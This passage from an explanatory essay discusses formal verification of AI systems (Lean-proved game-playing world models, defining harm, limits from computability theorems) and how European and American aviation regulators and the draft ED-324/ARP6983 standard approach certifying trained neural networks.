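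The system succeeded in all six runs, and Lean accepted every proof. In four runs, the proven minimum cost of winning was correct for the real game. In the other two it was too high, because the system had learned rules that were too restrictive. On one level it had not discovered that the block collects fuel by growing onto it, so it proved that a win costs at least 20 when the true minimum was 19. Its verdict that the level was unwinnable was still right for a budget of 18, but with a budget of 19 the same reasoning would have ruled out a possible win.

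A safety proof similarly claims that no sequence of events leads to disaster, but it can miss one that does if the world model lacks a rule. A cautious world model would guard against this by allowing too many events rather than too few, but its designers can't include a kind of event they haven't thought of.

When the researchers told the system that a cheaper win existed, it found its mistakes and produced correct proofs in both cases. They could give this hint because they had searched the game exhaustively. In the physical world, the first sign of a mistake might be an accident.

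Writing the rules down did make mistakes easier to find. In a separate test, the researchers put one wrong rule into a model and asked Claude to find a case where the model and the game disagreed. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. It succeeded in 29 when it also had a list of the rules the proof relied on, which an engineer investigating a failure of an ordinary neural network would not have. Telling Claude exactly which rule was wrong raised this only to 30.

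### Defining harm

A general-purpose assistant should avoid harming people, but harm is even harder to specify than a mouse. A surgeon cuts a patient to help them, and a true answer to a chemistry question can be useful to one person but dangerous if given to another. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions.

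One of their replies is to define harm separately for each use, which works for systems with a narrow job. For a grid controller, harm might mean overloading a line or cutting off a hospital, and engineers can state both as numerical limits. Another reply is to use several specifications at once, or a range of them learned from data, so that safety does not depend on a single definition. But a specification learned from examples has the same weakness as a trained model.

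So the approach is most convincing for an AI system that has a limited set of actions in a well-understood setting. An assistant that talks to anyone about anything has neither, but developers could still guarantee specific things about it. For example, they could ensure that it cannot send money without a person's approval by adding a check to the software that makes payments.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

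Some critics argue that AI verification is logically impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Therefore, no verifier can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe.

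It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe despite these theorems, as with the pump's check and the 123 libraries. The theorems also do not apply to a single run of a network of fixed size, because it always stops after a fixed number of steps. For such networks the obstacle is computing time.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a newer argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print them, and a million random digits almost certainly have a high one. Let x be a record of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and let P(x) mean that the output complies. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, no proof exists of the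 statement

P(x) and K(x) > n

If such a proof existed, a small program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the x that the proof mentions. That program would be a short description of x, so x could not have high complexity.

Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant record above a certain complexity, but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that a record is both compliant and that complex, while a verifier only has to prove that it is compliant. Suppose the record of a decision by the drug pump includes a long, noisy heart recording that no short program could reproduce. A checker can ignore the recording, read the rate, compare it with 5 and prove that the pump complied.

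Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision instead of looking for a universal verifier, and none of these theorems rules that out. A developer can refuse to run any program or carry out any action that lacks a valid proof, but will then also reject some safe ones because nobody has found their proofs.

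## What aviation regulators accept from learned components

An airline can't use a trained model in the cockpit until an aviation authority has accepted the evidence for it. By December 2026, European and American authorities had reached similar positions. They will consider a network if its failure would do limited harm and its training ends before the aircraft flies. They have not agreed on a way to approve a network whose failure could be catastrophic.

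### Why the existing software rules don't fit

DO-178C, the standard for engine-control software, relies heavily on tracing requirements to code and on measuring how much of the code the tests run. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why neither method works for a neural network.

Tracing fails because no single fitted number implements a requirement. If a network is required to advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left, thousands of numbers contribute to that advice, and the same numbers contribute to all its other advice.

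Measuring code coverage fails for a neural network because the network passes too easily. Suppose a programmer has left a stray instruction in engine software that makes it ignore the speed sensor above 12,000 metres. No requirement mentions this, so tests based on the requirements never run that line, and the coverage report shows a gap that somebody investigates. A network's code is little more than a loop that multiplies, adds and applies the same simple function to each unit. Any odd behaviour above 12,000 metres would come from the fitted numbers, not from a separate line of code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly picked input covered 100% of a network's code, but that coverage would reveal nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

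Developers could instead treat the fitted numbers as a data file that the program reads, like a configuration table. But DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour resulting from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

Level D avoids these problems because it has no objectives for detailed design or for how much of the code the tests run. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every level D objective under the existing standard if developers finish training it first and then give programmers a fixed set of formulas to implement. Levels A to C need a new kind of evidence.

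### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA calls its answer learning assurance. It developed the idea in a joint report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA wrote that year that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data would perform adequately on operational data not used in training. Bottou had raised much the same concern six years earlier.

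Learning assurance is all the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work well enough on new or slightly altered inputs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how EASA turns this definition into a development process.

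Aircraft developers usually work in a V shape, going down from the requirements to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the developers:

1. write requirements for the model and define its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work
2. collect and label data, check that they represent those conditions, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing
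3. train the model and freeze it
4. test the frozen model on data that played no part in training
5. convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse
6. test it as part of the larger system

The operational design domain is like the assumption in a contract. For a network with five numerical inputs, it can be a list of ranges, and a short program can check whether each input is in range. For a network that takes camera images, it might include "daylight" and "dry runway". Those conditions are harder for a program to check, and images that meet them can still differ in ways nobody listed.

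### What a generalisation bound can promise

EASA also asks for quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data its developers have. One of the simplest is

true error rate ≤ error rate on the training data + √[(ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. A larger N makes the bound weaker, because with more models to choose from, training is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

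A network the size of those for ACAS Xu has about 13,000 fitted numbers of 32 bits each, so N is about 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. With a million examples and α at 1%, the formula adds 38 percentage points to the measured error rate. Reducing that to one point would take about 1.4 billion examples.

A separate test set gives a much better limit. Because the developers have already chosen the model, N is 1, and 10,000 test examples add only 1.5 points. Researchers have also found tighter formulas for training data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis to meet this objective. But both limits calculated here assume that the examples and the data in use come from the same distribution, so neither is guaranteed to hold under distribution shift.

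EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project that the European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded to find practical methods. EASA says the project studied whether data are representative, how to guarantee generalisation, and how robust models are. EASA also expects monitoring after a model enters service. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect changes in the data and falling performance. Engine makers similarly monitor how airlines use their engines.

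### From guidance to rules

EASA has published most of this material in concept papers, which are guidance rather than law, but it can make them binding on a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition for small aeroplanes, required applicants to meet each applicable objective in the agency's first concept paper.

The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. EASA said it would at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and no parts at assurance level A or B. It also does not let developers assign a network a lower assurance level just because it is one part of a larger system.

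On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposed rules set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a response from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association objects to "black box" systems whose decisions people cannot understand or track, and says that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding.

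The comment period closed in March, and EASA still had not published its responses in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA had promised it for 2026 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025), but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

EASA has proposed extending its guidance to more ambitious systems. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge. It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or there may be no human user during the operation (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August.

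### A network that recommends cruise levels

The FAA began with individual projects instead of a general framework. When a company proposes something the rules do not cover, the FAA and the company can record in an "issue paper" how the company will show that its product is safe. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA advises starting with low-criticality functions. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and says the first approvals will be for learned systems.

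Collins Aerospace took this approach with a program that recommends a cruise level, the altitude at which an airliner flies for most of its journey. The best altitude depends on factors like the aircraft's weight and the wind. An existing algorithm could calculate it but needed a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function needs only assurance level D.

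Collins first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the source and preparation of its training data, and the training procedure
- test results showing that it met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on a method for showing that the network complies with the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording it. An issue paper settles what evidence a company must provide, but does not give it permission to install the product. The method applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that the FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only a small part of the software.

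*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the network "wasn't a new capability" and that the company aimed to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took over a year. Ford also stressed that the model is frozen after training, so the same input always gives the same output. That makes the network easier to test, but Bottou's object recogniser could be just as repeatable and still be wrong about every unfamiliar picture.

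The cruise-level network is a favourable case in other ways. The older algorithm can serve as a reference program, whereas no such program exists for recognising mice or pedestrians. A poor recommendation would usually only waste fuel, and a pilot can reject an absurd one. Dmitriev and colleagues had already found that a network could satisfy the existing software standard at Level D. The agreement therefore shows that the FAA will accept a trained model for a modest task, but provides little evidence about more critical tasks.

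Case-by-case agreements can be slow. A bill before Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan to improve the issue paper process, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

### Six characteristics of a finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and provide evidence that the finished system meets them. The first two columns below follow the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the third gives invented examples for a cruise-level network.

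| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the developers' data | Matches the older algorithm in 99% of cases |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its operational design domain | Never recommends a level above the aircraft's limit |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Adds less than 0.5% to fuel use on average |
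| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the fuel limit holds |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A 1% change in weight moves the advice by at most one level |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples from every part of the permitted range of weights and winds |

A verifier might be able to prove the behaviour and sensitivity examples if the network is small and has few inputs. The fuel requirements need data from realistic flights. Data completeness would be the hardest requirement to meet for a network that uses camera images, because developers cannot divide all possible images into a manageable number of ranges.

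The FAA is also exploring a more flexible kind of safety case. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied an approach called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. Developers using it must argue that their requirements capture what people want, that the product meets those requirements, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The third claim is difficult to argue for a neural network, because nobody can separate the fitted numbers that help meet the requirements from those that do something else.

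### The draft international standard

Manufacturers would prefer to follow one set of rules on both sides of the Atlantic. DO-178C became a shared standard because an international committee wrote it and the American and European authorities accepted it. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

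The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), will cover only models trained offline on labelled examples. Developers must still analyse what could happen if the system failed, and they may not use the standard if that analysis calls for assurance level A or B. This leaves levels C and D, since failures at level E have no effect on safety. The draft also covers air traffic control, with equivalent limits. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

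Like EASA, the committee uses a W-shaped process. The committee groups one or more models with the software that prepares their data into a "machine learning constituent", which developers treat as a single unit when they gather evidence. After training, the usual software and hardware standards apply to the code and the chips. Someone must also check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's equipment as it did in the developers' tests.

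The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027. EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support the agency's rules.

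The FAA is concerned instead that the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the resulting model. The agency accepts DO-178C, which also relies on evidence about the development process, but reviewers of conventional software can read the program that the process produced. A regulator who looked only at the process would have to give the same verdict to all 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' image-recognition networks, even though they performed differently on pixelated pictures.

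Tests of the finished model can't replace evidence about the process either. A test score is only as reliable as the test data, and an inspector has to know how the developers collected that data and whether they kept it out of training. The draft does include verification of the trained model, so the FAA objects to the balance between the two kinds of evidence.

### Approvals since 2025

Companies have repeatedly missed the dates by which they expected approval. An old roadmap from Daedalean planned level C certification in 2023 for a system that detects other aircraft, and level B certification in 2024 for a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Daedalean and its American partner Avidyne later expected to certify their traffic detector, PilotEye, by the end of 2024 or early 2025 (Warwick, 2024, *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*). At the Paris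 air show in 2025, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told the journalist Alex Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities, but the certification was still to come.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system warning pilots of a runway overrun might come first. As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced an approval that clearly covers a trained model in the cockpit.

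Universal Avionics' Aperture comes close to being an approved learned component. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* reports that the FAA authorised the system, which combines cameras and sensors with machine learning for tasks such as detecting obstacles. The report does not establish that the authorisation covered the learned functions, and a manufacturer can get approval for the basic equipment before adding other functions.

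### Why levels A and B are excluded

The exclusion of levels A and B could be taken as confirmation of Bottou's argument. Marcus held up aviation as the example of sound guarantees, and the industry does not yet allow trained models where failure would be most serious. EASA's stated reason is partly technical, since developers lack accepted methods of assurance. Conventional software at those levels depends on traceability and thorough coverage, and regulators and industry have not agreed on what should replace them for a network. The committee's slides also describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors, which is close to what Bottou meant by a weak contract.

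The exclusion could also reflect aviation's caution about anything new. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of new technology, and EASA also cites limited operational experience. Both expect to revisit their restrictions. The moderator of Ford's panel, who had spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, said that electronic cockpit displays, fly-by-wire controls and satellite navigation had all faced uncertainty until somebody certified the first version.

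The comparison with fly-by-wire is limited because inspectors could trace that software to its requirements, even though the controls were new to airliners. Experience with networks at levels C and D will reveal some of the ways they fail, but it won't show that a level A network meets the one-in-a-billion target, because testing can't establish a failure rate that low.

However, the exclusion is also broader than Bottou's argument can justify. It applies to networks that interpret camera images and also to a small network with five inputs, even if a verifier has proved that the small network closely matches a trusted program throughout its operational design domain. The small network's contract is not weak in Bottou's sense, so caution about novelty explains its exclusion better than his argument does. If regulators later admit small verified networks to level A or B but still exclude those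 that rely on cameras, their reasons will be much closer to Bottou's.
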